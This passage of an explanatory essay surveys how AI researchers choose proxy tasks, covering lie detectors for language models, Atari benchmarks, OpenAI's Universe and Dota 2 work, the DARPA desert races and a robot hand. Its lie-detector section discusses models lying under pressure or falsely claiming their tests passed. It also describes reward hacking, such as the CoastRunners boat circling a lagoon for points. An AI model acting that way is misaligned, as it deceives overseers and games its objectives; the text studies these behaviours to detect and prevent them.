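At the other extreme, every method does about as well as guessing. Suppose a detector has to tell lies from truths in 100 statements, half of them lies. The standard error of its accuracy $p$ on $n$ statements is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 5 percentage points when $p = 0.5$ and $n = 100$. Scores of 48% and 53% could easily come from two equally useless detectors. The researchers wouldn't know which to improve, or whether the labels were wrong.

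It's hard to guess the right difficulty in advance, so it helps if researchers can adjust the task. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to offer little when data were plentiful, and looked for an advantage in harder conditions. They trained probes on 20 amounts of data, from 2 examples to 1,024. They also varied the share of examples in one class from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the training labels at random. On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. This is stronger evidence than a failure at a single level of difficulty, which might have been the wrong one.

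A task can also be the right difficulty but too far from the goal. Google DeepMind's team asks for a more convincing North Star and proxy task when a project uses tiny models, because the results may depend on quirks that larger models don't share. The team sometimes recommends waiting. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in that reasoning would be extremely important, but the team is too unsure what such models will look like to study the problem productively now.

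### A lie detector, from goal to stopping rule

Suppose the long-term goal is to catch an AI system that is scheming against its developers. One obstacle is that people may not be able to tell when it is deceiving them, so the North Star is to detect deception in future systems. The team suggests a proxy task of detecting lies that current models tell in natural situations, such as when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests.

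The team warns about a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. If a test has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and 90 of the lies come with an admission, a keyword search could catch those 90 with no false alarms. It would be right on 190 of 200 cases, or 95%. On a second test where only 5 of the 100 lies come with an admission, the same search would be right on 105 cases, or 52.5%. Someone who saw only the first score might think they had nearly solved lie detection.

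The keyword search should therefore be one of the simple methods that a new detector has to beat. The test should also include kinds of lies that the detector wasn't trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a test like this, with a separate probe for each of four language models. To keep honest mistakes out of the data, a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

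The researchers then score the same probes on up to three other kinds of lie. In the first, a model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful purpose. In the second, it responds to this pressure by choosing a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Only one of the four models has data for all three kinds, so averaging over the available kinds would not compare the models fairly.

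Labels are a deeper problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. They want to detect *strategic* deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. But a model that lies when instructed to may only be playing a role, a prompt may change what a model believes so that an apparent lie is sincere, and some deceptive behaviour is just a habit.

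One example of a habit is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could try something similar with a model that falsely claims its tests passed, by telling it that the user has already seen the results and checking whether it still makes the claim. A model that lies only when the lie could work is a better example of strategic deception.

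Given these problems, the researchers could agree on the following rules before they begin. They would also need to define "beats", for example as catching at least 10 percentage points more lies with the same number of false alarms.

| Result after two weeks | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find lies that the researchers are willing to label with confidence | Stop, and wait for better examples |
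| A keyword search catches nearly all the lies | Use lies without admissions |
| No method beats guessing, even on familiar kinds of lie | Check the labels, then try an easier kind |
| The probe beats simple methods on familiar lies but not on new kinds | Allow one extension to fix this, then drop the method |
| The probe beats simple methods on both | Continue, and add another kind of lie |

Google DeepMind's team says the first decision would be reasonable today. Even with the last result, a probe could detect every kind of lie in the test and still miss a future system's strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that training on simple cases and hoping it generalises to complex ones has often worked in machine learning, but researchers need examples of the complex cases to find out whether it has worked this time.

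### Drifting tasks and neglected understanding

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review, broadly supports the team's method but points out that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had silently stopped tracking its North Star. The team does recommend that researchers regularly challenge their own proxy task by asking how it could diverge from the real goal and what happens on different data. They also recommend adjusting or replacing the task if it no longer tracks the North Star.

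Researchers who follow this advice can catch some kinds of drift. If a lie detector improves from 80% to 95% on familiar lies but stays at 60% on new ones, they can see that they are fitting the familiar test. If they check the new lies every week, though, they will gradually start fitting those too and will need another set. No set available now contains the lies of a much more capable system, so the reviewer's objection still stands for the case that matters most. The SAE work is a reason to take that objection seriously. The team spent about six months on reconstruction error, and only a different task revealed how little they had learned from that score.

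In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the team's method makes looking inside a model, which takes extra effort, compete with simple techniques that don't require it. He worries that over time only projects that improved a number will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. His example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The description might be useful for monitoring, but it can include reasoning that never took place, and nobody can trace which part of the activity produced it.

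The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Other researchers' experiments with planted hidden objectives do this, and so does testing a falsifiable prediction from any explanation. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals. A project like this doesn't have to beat a simpler method, because its result is the explanation.

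That is a good reply for projects that mainly produce explanations. But the team also thinks most useful safety work on today's models contributes methods, since facts about a current model may not hold for a later one. Methods have to beat simple alternatives, so most projects would still face the competition Yogesh objects to. The time limit would also be a problem for explanations that take much longer than a few weeks to yield a prediction. The team still wants some researchers to pursue complete reverse-engineering, as one bet among several, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to give up.

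## Game projects in reinforcement learning and the problems they exposed

Video games already have scores, so researchers who train agents on them can skip much of the work of inventing a proxy task. They still have to find out what the score measures, and they often learn this from unexpected results. An agent may score nothing at a game that looks no harder than the rest, or score very well while doing something no human player would do. The researchers watch the agent play and vary the conditions until they find the cause. Then they name the problem and build a test that an agent can pass only by dealing with it.

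OpenAI's project on the video game Dota 2 exposed a fault in its own training system. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the machines playing practice games at first sent their data only when a game ended. By then the data could be several hours old and the network had changed thousands of times. Training on the old games often did nothing or made the network worse. The team called the problem *staleness* and defined it as $M - N$, where version $N$ of the network played the game and version $M$ is the one in training. In experiments that delayed the data on purpose, a delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, slowed learning significantly. In the final system, the machines sent data about every 30 seconds of play, which kept staleness between 0 and 1.

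One team could find and fix that fault by itself. The problems in Atari games took several research groups and several years.

### Atari games and rare rewards

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that connects a learning program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues took general competence as the long-term goal and offered Atari as an "achievable stepping stone" towards it. They wanted the games to be varied, interesting to people, and designed by somebody else so that researchers couldn't shape the tasks to suit their own methods.

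The agent sees the screen, 160 pixels by 210, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from a list of 123 suitable titles. They ran one standard learning algorithm with five ways of describing the state of the game. Each agent played 5,000 practice games and then 500 more without learning.

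| Game | Best learning agent | Best simple policy | Beginner | Search with a copy of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 650 | 620 | 290,700 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 451 | 156 | 5,132 |
| Boxing | 44 | −1 | −2 | 100 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 712 | 6,087 | 12,860 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 2 | 820 | 22,610 |

The simple policies included repeating one action for the whole game. The beginner was a person who had never played Atari. The search method in the last column could try out moves in a perfect copy of the game before choosing one, and it took about 15 seconds to choose each move.

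The learning agents did better than the simple policies in 40 of 55 games. The best of them also beat the beginner in the five games above, but this was a weak standard, since the search method's score in Asterix was almost 300 times higher. Testing on separate games was also useful because it showed that one way of describing the screen, which tried to pick out objects, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the others.

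In some games, the score did not reliably measure how well an agent played. In Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that didn't play never lost a point. An agent could also prolong a match forever by never serving, so the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets researchers end a game after a set number of frames.

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, made Atari famous. According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, it was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games. DQN trains a neural network $q(s, a)$ to estimate how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, training adjusts the network to shrink the difference

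$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{q}(s', a') - q(s, a).$$

Here $R$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\tilde{q}$ is an older copy of the network. The value of a move is the immediate reward plus the value of the best next move.

DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores an underground temple full of traps, while DeepMind's human tester averaged more than 4,000 points. Bellemare and colleagues had already picked out this game in 2012, when it seemed to them to need high-level planning far beyond the methods of the time.

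A more basic obstacle was that an agent that starts out acting at random almost never reaches the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge. That reward is for reaching a key, after a long series of climbs and jumps in which one mistake can kill the character. Until the agent gets there, $R$ is always zero, and if the network's estimates start near zero, the difference above is close to zero too. The network then learns almost nothing, however good the agent might be at planning.

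As a rough illustration, suppose that reaching the first reward took just ten correct choices in a row, each from 18 actions. A random player would need about $18^{10}$ attempts on average, or 3.6 trillion. At 12 choices a second, that is about 94,000 years of play. The real game allows more leeway at each step, since many routes lead to the key, but reaching it takes far more than ten steps.

Researchers call this the problem of exploration under *sparse rewards*. One common response is to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, for example by training it on

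$$R + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times it has been in situation $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, which pushes the agent to move on. On a video screen almost every picture differs slightly from every earlier one, so researchers also had to find ways to count similar screens together.

Montezuma's Revenge became a standard test for such methods. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most reinforcement learning papers had used the ALE since its release, and it used the ALE too so that its results could be compared with existing research. In November 2018, researchers at Uber announced that an algorithm called Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. It kept a record of promising places, went back to one, and explored from there. It could go back by restoring a saved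 copy of the game, which the ALE had allowed from the start.

### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Restoring a saved game works so well because the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Each game in the original ALE starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same results. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore get a high score by memorising one good sequence of moves, without learning to respond to anything on the screen. Readers could not tell this apart from skill by looking only at the scores.

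Research groups had added randomness in different ways, which made their results harder to compare. Machado and colleagues proposed a standard method, *sticky actions*, and built it into a new version of the ALE. At each frame, the game has some probability, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using its new one. At that rate, a memorised script that changes action 20 times makes every change on time in only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of games. Unlike a script, an agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late jump.

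Machado and colleagues also found that hundreds of papers had used the ALE under different rules. Some researchers ended a practice game when the agent lost a life, and others only when it had lost all its lives. Some adjusted their methods separately for each game, although the test games were originally meant to prevent this. Early work gave every agent the same number of practice games, which favoured quick learners because a better player survives longer and gets more practice from each game. Machado and colleagues recommended measuring practice in frames instead.

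Another problem was that DQN's training reward didn't quite match the game score researchers used to compare agents. Points vary enormously between games, so DQN counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. That let the same settings work for many games, but it also meant an agent got the same reward for gaining 10 points as for gaining 1,000.

Agents have now saturated the Atari benchmark by its most common standard, the reference human score. In 2020, DeepMind reported that its Agent57 had beaten that score on all 57 games in the usual set. But DQN and Agent57 each trained a separate network for every game. Their success is evidence that one algorithm can learn many games, whereas OpenAI's 2016 plan had asked for a single agent that could play them. Researchers still use Atari, often to compare how much agents can learn from about two hours of play.

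### Why Universe couldn't measure progress

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a software platform aimed at developing one agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly (OpenAI, *Universe*, 2016). Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which could then be applied to robotics or language.

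The agent used a computer as a person does, through screen pixels and a virtual keyboard and mouse, so almost any program could become a task. The first release had 1,000 Flash games, 100 of them with reward functions, along with the Atari games and 80 small browser exercises, such as clicking a particular button.

Universe games kept running while the agent chose its move, whereas an ALE game pauses until the agent acts. OpenAI measured the agent's average reaction time at 40 milliseconds when everything ran on one machine, 80 over a local network and 150 over the public internet. At 60 frames a second, the agent would be reacting to a picture about two frames old on one machine and nine frames old over the internet. Two laboratories could therefore run the same agent on the same game and get different scores because one had a slower connection.

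The delay also makes learning harder. If a reward arrives nine frames after the agent presses a key, the agent may have pressed several others by then, and the training software can't easily determine which key press earned it. When the delay keeps changing, the software can't correct for it by a fixed amount.

OpenAI knew about the delays and regarded them as realistic. As a check, it trained an agent on Pong at four times the normal speed. After an hour of training, the agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. Its agents also learned several racing games. So Universe agents could learn, at least in games where rewards came often.

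Attempting this on a large scale caused problems. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) says that the company couldn't get good results from Universe, and attributes this to the asynchronous play and two other faults, one of which was that Universe could only run in real time. The ALE can run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times normal speed. At five minutes a game, the 5,000 practice games in the 2012 experiments would take more than 17 days in real time and about four hours at the ALE's top speed, not counting the agent's computing time.

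The other fault was that score readings were often unreliable. Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for a program to look them up, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the number on the screen. When the network misread a number, the agent received the wrong reward, and any test based on that reward was wrong too.

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI only later worked out why asynchronous play was so hard to combine with machine learning. He called the project a little ahead of its time.

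The replacement was Gym Retro, which runs classic console games in an emulator, as the ALE does. In 2018, OpenAI used it for a contest on transfer. Competitors could train on existing levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, and OpenAI then tested their algorithms on levels it had made for the contest. Two years earlier, Brockman and colleagues had thought such a hidden test would take too much computation for Gym. Each algorithm got a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, on each new level. OpenAI's own standard algorithm scored nearly twice as high on the new levels when it had first practiced on the training levels. People still did much better after two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level.

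This question was far narrower than the one Universe was built for, because the new levels all belonged to one game, but other people could check the answer. OpenAI deprecated Universe in favour of *Gym Retro*, whose repository has been archived since 29 May 2026.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known result from Universe came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each lap to knock over the same three targets just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

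The CoastRunners agent had learned how to collect points, and more training would only have made the boat better at circling. An agent that fails at Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, has not found the reward. OpenAI had chosen the on-screen score because Universe could read it, and had no equally convenient measure of progress round the course.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a fault in *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to the real objective. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can also change which policy is best. It is safe in this respect if the extra reward for going from situation $s$ to $s'$ has the form

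$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is a number that the designer assigns to each situation. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the boat passes through $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. The intermediate terms cancel, and its extra reward comes to

$$\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

A designer could set $\Phi$ to the distance covered along the course, so that the boat gains reward as it moves forward and loses the same amount when it goes back. If the boat returns to where it started, these gains and losses add up to zero. With targets that reappear, the boat earns more reward on each lap of the lagoon. The formula does not supply the underlying reward, so somebody still has to program the computer to recognise that the boat has finished.

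OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could learn by imitating people, who mostly try to finish the race, or people could judge its runs, an idea that OpenAI and DeepMind soon tested. It might also learn from many racing games that the goal is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that an agent trained this last way might learn that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and assume the same in a setting where the consequences are serious.

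Machado and colleagues also reported loops of small rewards in some Atari games, and OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) describes "numerous examples" of what it calls reward farming, including characters stuck in endless loops in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance. These games had different designers, none of whom set out to test for reward loops, so the problem is hard to attribute to one badly designed boat race.

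Researchers have found reward hacking difficult to define precisely. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, begins with the boat-racing example and says that people know reward hacking when they see it. He proposes comparing the agent with a reference set of behaviours. Among ordinary players, for example, hitting more targets probably goes with getting further round the course. The problem arises when an agent pursues targets in ways that ordinary players never would, and does worse in the race as a result. To prevent this, he suggests keeping the agent close to the reference behaviour while it pursues the reward.

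### Why OpenAI chose Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, collects gold to buy equipment, and tries to destroy a building in the enemy's base. Professionals competed for more than $35 million at the 2019 world championship.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in an interview transcribed by gwern why OpenAI chose Dota, which he thought Elon Musk had suggested. OpenAI wanted a game so complicated that nobody could deny the progress if an agent learned to play it. Zaremba contrasted this with simulated walking robots, which researchers had been able to train for years without getting the results to work on real robots. Dota players devote their lives to the game and would look for ways to beat the agent.

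| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a typical game | 80 | 150 | about 20,000 |
| Values observed at each decision | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Available actions at each decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |

Dota also hides most of the map. A team sees only what is near its own units and buildings, and has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere.

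OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. The network had about 159 million parameters and a memory of earlier observations. It learned by *self-play*, playing against its latest version in 80% of practice games and older versions in the rest. Self-play kept its opponents fairly close to its own strength, and including older versions helped keep it from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies.

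The learning algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which already existed. After a stretch of play, PPO estimates the *advantage* $A$ of each action, or how much better things went than expected. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but only within limits. If $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

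where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a good action that the agent chose 10% of the time. PPO gains nothing by raising its probability beyond 12% in that round. The agent's estimates come from games that its old policy played, and they become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from it.

### A shaped reward that mostly worked

The objective was to win, but an agent rewarded only for winning would have received a reward once in about 20,000 decisions, a problem like the one in Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI therefore added rewards for events such as collecting resources, and took account of characters dying. Team members who knew the game chose these rewards at the start and made only minor changes later. Berner and colleagues report that the added rewards were important for successful training.

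A shaped reward for gold might have produced heroes who collected gold and never attacked, much like the boat in the lagoon. OpenAI reduced this danger by subtracting the other team's reward from each team's own. If both teams farm peacefully and gather 500 gold each, neither gets any net reward for it.

OpenAI also evaluated the agent separately from the shaped reward, by tracking how often it won against a fixed set of other agents during training and by arranging games against people. In CoastRunners, the points were both the training reward and the benchmark score, so only somebody watching could tell that something was wrong. If the Dota agent had farmed gold and lost, the losses would have shown up in the results. The shaped reward probably still affected how OpenAI Five played, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge.

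They measured how far ahead the agent's rewards reached by

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A $\gamma$ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When they took a skilled agent and continued training it with longer horizons, up to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more often, though the gains got smaller.

When OpenAI announced Gym Retro in May 2018, it said that existing algorithms, even ones like PPO that did well elsewhere, struggled with games that required planning more than a few seconds ahead. Five weeks later, it began its main Dota run with PPO. That run is good evidence that the limit on planning was partly a matter of scale, but weaker evidence about rare rewards, because OpenAI had made the rewards frequent.

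### The cost of scale, and surgery on a trained network

By the time it played the world champions, OpenAI Five had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. The figure covers only the machines that adjusted the network, which were about 30% of the cost. Playing the practice games and choosing the moves made up about 60%. The figure also leaves out small experiments and false starts, and Berner and colleagues advise treating it with great caution.

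More hardware helped less than the team had hoped. In early training, processing eight times as much data in each update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. Reusing data instead of playing new games slowed learning. Training took about twice as long when each piece of data was used two or three times, and with eight uses the agent might never learn to play competently.

Training lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and both the game and OpenAI's code changed during that time. Valve, the company that makes Dota, released new versions with different items and maps. OpenAI added game features, enlarged the network, and in August 2018 removed some observations that it labelled "cheating". Researchers normally restart training after changes like these. OpenAI instead developed a set of techniques called *surgery* to carry the trained network over.

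In the simplest case, the new network $\hat\pi$ should behave exactly like the old one, $\pi$, for every observation $o$:

$$\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o).$$

Suppose a network has two layers, $y = W_1 x + b_1$ and $z = W_2 y + b_2$, and the team wants to make $y$ longer. It can fill the new part of $W_1$ with random values and the new part of $W_2$ with zeros. The output $z$ then stays the same for every $x$, and training can gradually move the zeros to useful values. If all the new connections had random values, they would add noise to the rest of the network and destroy what the agent has learned. The team could not keep the output exactly the same when the game itself changed, so it settled for an approximation in those cases.

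OpenAI performed more than 20 successful surgeries on its Dota agent, about one every two weeks. One moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions.

To assess the drawbacks and benefits of surgery, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and the final version of the game. After two months and 150±5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the computing used for the original agent, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If OpenAI had spent two months retraining after each of 20 changes, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive because they would have made fewer changes if each had required retraining.

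Surgery saved a lot of time, but the network that went through it levelled off below one trained from scratch. OpenAI couldn't have started with Rerun, because it learned what the final system should look like only by building the earlier ones. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery on tasks that researchers already understand.

### Wins, losses and abandoned games

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. Berner and colleagues describe it as the first time an AI system had beaten the world champions in an esport. Because two games couldn't show how well the agent would handle unfamiliar strategies, they opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April.

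OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. OpenAI counted these as wins because players often left when they were losing, although a few probably left for personal or technical reasons. Excluding the abandoned games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

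Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team won more than once and may have found a weakness it could exploit again. The public games tested for such weaknesses better than the match against OG did, but four days is not long for people to study an opponent.

OpenAI had also simplified the game. Its agent could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and its human opponents had to choose from the same 17. This left about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five, compared with about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ for all 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the network, decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that carries items to them. Berner and colleagues believed the agent could eventually play better without these rules, but they didn't test this in the match.

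OpenAI Five also received lists of data instead of looking at the screen. The data covered everything a person could see, all at once, while a person has to click around the map. Drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed, and OpenAI wanted to study strategy more than vision. The agent reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person. Berner and colleagues don't think these differences introduced significant bias. The slight advantage in speed and the complete view probably helped in large fights, which the agent relied on heavily, but no experiment removed these advantages to measure their effect.

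### One game instead of many

In 2016, OpenAI planned to build a single agent that could play any game in its initial metric. OpenAI Five played only part of one game, Dota 2, and could not have played Pong because it could not take screen images as input. By 2019, OpenAI had solved a much harder game than those in the plan but had made little visible progress toward a single agent that could play them all.

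The plan did better at its second purpose, developing general learning algorithms along the way, although the algorithm itself wasn't new. When the Dota project began, Zaremba recalls, people said the reinforcement learning of the time had no chance, and some at OpenAI had thought the whole approach might be a dead end. The team considered several other kinds of method, but was surprised to find that "methods that already exist, with appropriate scale work extremely well."

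DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached professional level in the strategy game StarCraft II at about the same time, supports this conclusion because it also combined reinforcement learning with a very large amount of play. However, AlphaStar learned partly from records of human games and trained against a league of specialised opponents, so it isn't a repeat of the same experiment.

OpenAI also used the same training software, Rapid, to train a robot hand. The measurements of staleness and repeated data could be useful to anyone who trains agents at this scale, though the exact numbers come from early training on one game.

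The trained network, the reward function and the scripts were made only for Dota, and Zaremba said that a decent amount of the work was specific to it. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. That would cover many games but leave out most of the long-term goal, since housework and conversation have no opposing team and no simulator that is both fast and accurate.

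Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, is harsher. He told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that the years spent on reinforcement learning in games were "a misstep". He had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, and wanted agents that did something more like an accountant's job. His own part of Universe, an agent that operated web pages, came "way too early". It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and was rewarded too rarely to learn anything. He thinks researchers first needed networks that had learned from large amounts of text.

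Karpathy, with hindsight, objects mainly to the order in which the work was done. He points out that people now train agents to use computers by starting from a language model. A model that can read a web page can use the text to guess which button to press, so it reaches a reward far sooner than an agent that clicks at random. OpenAI Five learned Dota from self-play alone, so it couldn't show whether starting from a language model would have helped.

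## Robotics projects, from desert races to a robot hand

OpenAI could run a huge number of Dota games at once, and the game's rules determined the winner. But a physical robot makes one attempt at a time, its parts wear out, and researchers usually have to invent the test. DARPA tested driverless vehicles by holding a race.

### Two races across the desert

The long-term goal came from the US Congress, which wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that by 2002, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced little except a few slow prototypes. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that researchers had been working on increasingly hard navigation problems at very low speeds, assuming that faster computers would speed the vehicles up later.

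DARPA reversed the order by fixing a useful speed and making the navigation easier. A vehicle had to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in less than 10 hours, an average of more than 14.2 miles an hour, with nobody on board or steering remotely. The organisers gave each team the route as a list of closely spaced coordinates, so the vehicle had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles but didn't have to plan its own route. The fastest team to finish in time would win $1 million.

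No vehicle came close to finishing the course on 13 March 2004. The best one, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck on a bank of earth after 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course. A football-sized rock stopped another at mile 6. One stopped on a steep hill because its software didn't apply enough throttle, and a large truck called TerraMax kept backing away from bushes. Some vehicles followed the coordinates accurately but couldn't sense what was in front of them, while others braked for obstacles that weren't there.

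DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, told Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." He had wanted to get people interested in the problem. DARPA's report counted the race as a success partly because of 450 television news segments and 45 million hits on its websites, which mostly measure publicity. The applications for the next race were better evidence, since 160 of the 195 came from new teams.

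| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles selected for the race | 15 | 23 |
| Greatest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, of which 4 took less than 10 hours |

Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the 2005 race in 6 hours and 53 minutes. TerraMax also finished, but needed a second day. The route was new and slightly shorter, but that can't explain most of the improvement, since 21 of the 23 vehicles went further than the best one had in 2004.

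DARPA (2006) attributed the improvement largely to software, because every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's team, which included researchers from Volkswagen, based its car on an ordinary Volkswagen off-road model and had a rough version of the complete system driving by December 2004. The car then drove itself for many hundreds of miles in tests. DARPA was especially impressed by software that learned from experience which sensor readings indicated passable ground.

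DARPA also learned that cheaper tests could predict the result. Its staff scored a five-minute video from each team, visited 118 teams to watch three runs on a 200-metre course, and then held trials at a racetrack. Vehicles that did well at each of these stages tended to do well in the desert. The race itself cost DARPA about $7.8 million, excluding the prize and the teams' own spending, and needed more than 200 staff in the last two weeks.

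The winning car was still far from practical use. Stanford's team received the exact route, with a speed limit for each part, two hours before the start. A DARPA vehicle with a remote stop switch followed every competitor. Nobody tested the cars among pedestrians or in town traffic, and DARPA told Congress that driving safely in all environments "remains a challenge". A year before Congress's deadline, DARPA (2014) listed a TerraMax developed for the Marine Corps among the efforts to improve and deploy the technology. The race had helped produce methods and people that other projects could use, but it couldn't measure how close the military was to the original goal.

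### A block in a robot's palm

OpenAI's 2016 plan for a household robot had no course, distance or time limit. By 2018, its robotics team was measuring a much narrower task, in which a robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to a particular orientation. Each time the hand succeeded, the team set a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets, and the score was the number of targets reached.

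This is easy for a person but was very hard for a robot. The Shadow Dexterous Hand can move in 24 separate ways, compared with 7 for a typical robot arm, and tendons pull its joints. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* that the hand had been on sale since 2005 but few used it, probably because it was so difficult to control.

The team trained the hand by reinforcement learning, with the same code that OpenAI had built for Dota 2. If $d_t$ is the angle between the block and its target before a movement, the reward for that movement was

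$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}.$$

The hand also got 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. If the block starts 1.5 radians from the target and ends 0.3 radians away, the small rewards for changes in that angle add up to 1.2, whichever way the block turned. Turning it back and forth adds nothing to the total, as with a boat rewarded for its distance along the course.

A real hand would have needed years of practice, so the team trained with a simulated one, which collected about 100 years of experience in 50 hours on 384 machines. But the simulator treated every object as rigid, while the real hand had rubber fingertips and tendons that stretched. Contact forces were also hard to simulate, which mattered because the hand could only move the block by touching it. A policy that relied on the simulator's exact physics would probably have failed on the real hand.

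The team dealt with this through *domain randomisation*, which means training a policy in many versions of the simulation with different physical properties. At the start of each practice run, the software multiplied the masses of the block and the parts of the hand by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and the friction between surfaces by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. It also varied the block's size by up to 5% and added noise to what the policy observed. The policy could cope with the real hand if the hand was similar enough to the whole collection of simulations, even if it matched none of them exactly.

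The policy also had a memory, so the hand's first few movements could be used to estimate things a single observation doesn't show, such as how heavy a block is or how quickly a finger moves. In simulation, the policy achieved about twice as many rotations as one without a memory.

OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) gives these results for the real hand. The team tracked the block's position with either a motion-tracking system or a separate network that estimated it from three cameras.

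| Training | How the system located the block | Best trial | Median trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Cameras | 46 | 11.5 |
| Randomised | Motion tracking | 50 | 13 |
| Not randomised | Motion tracking | 6 | 0 |

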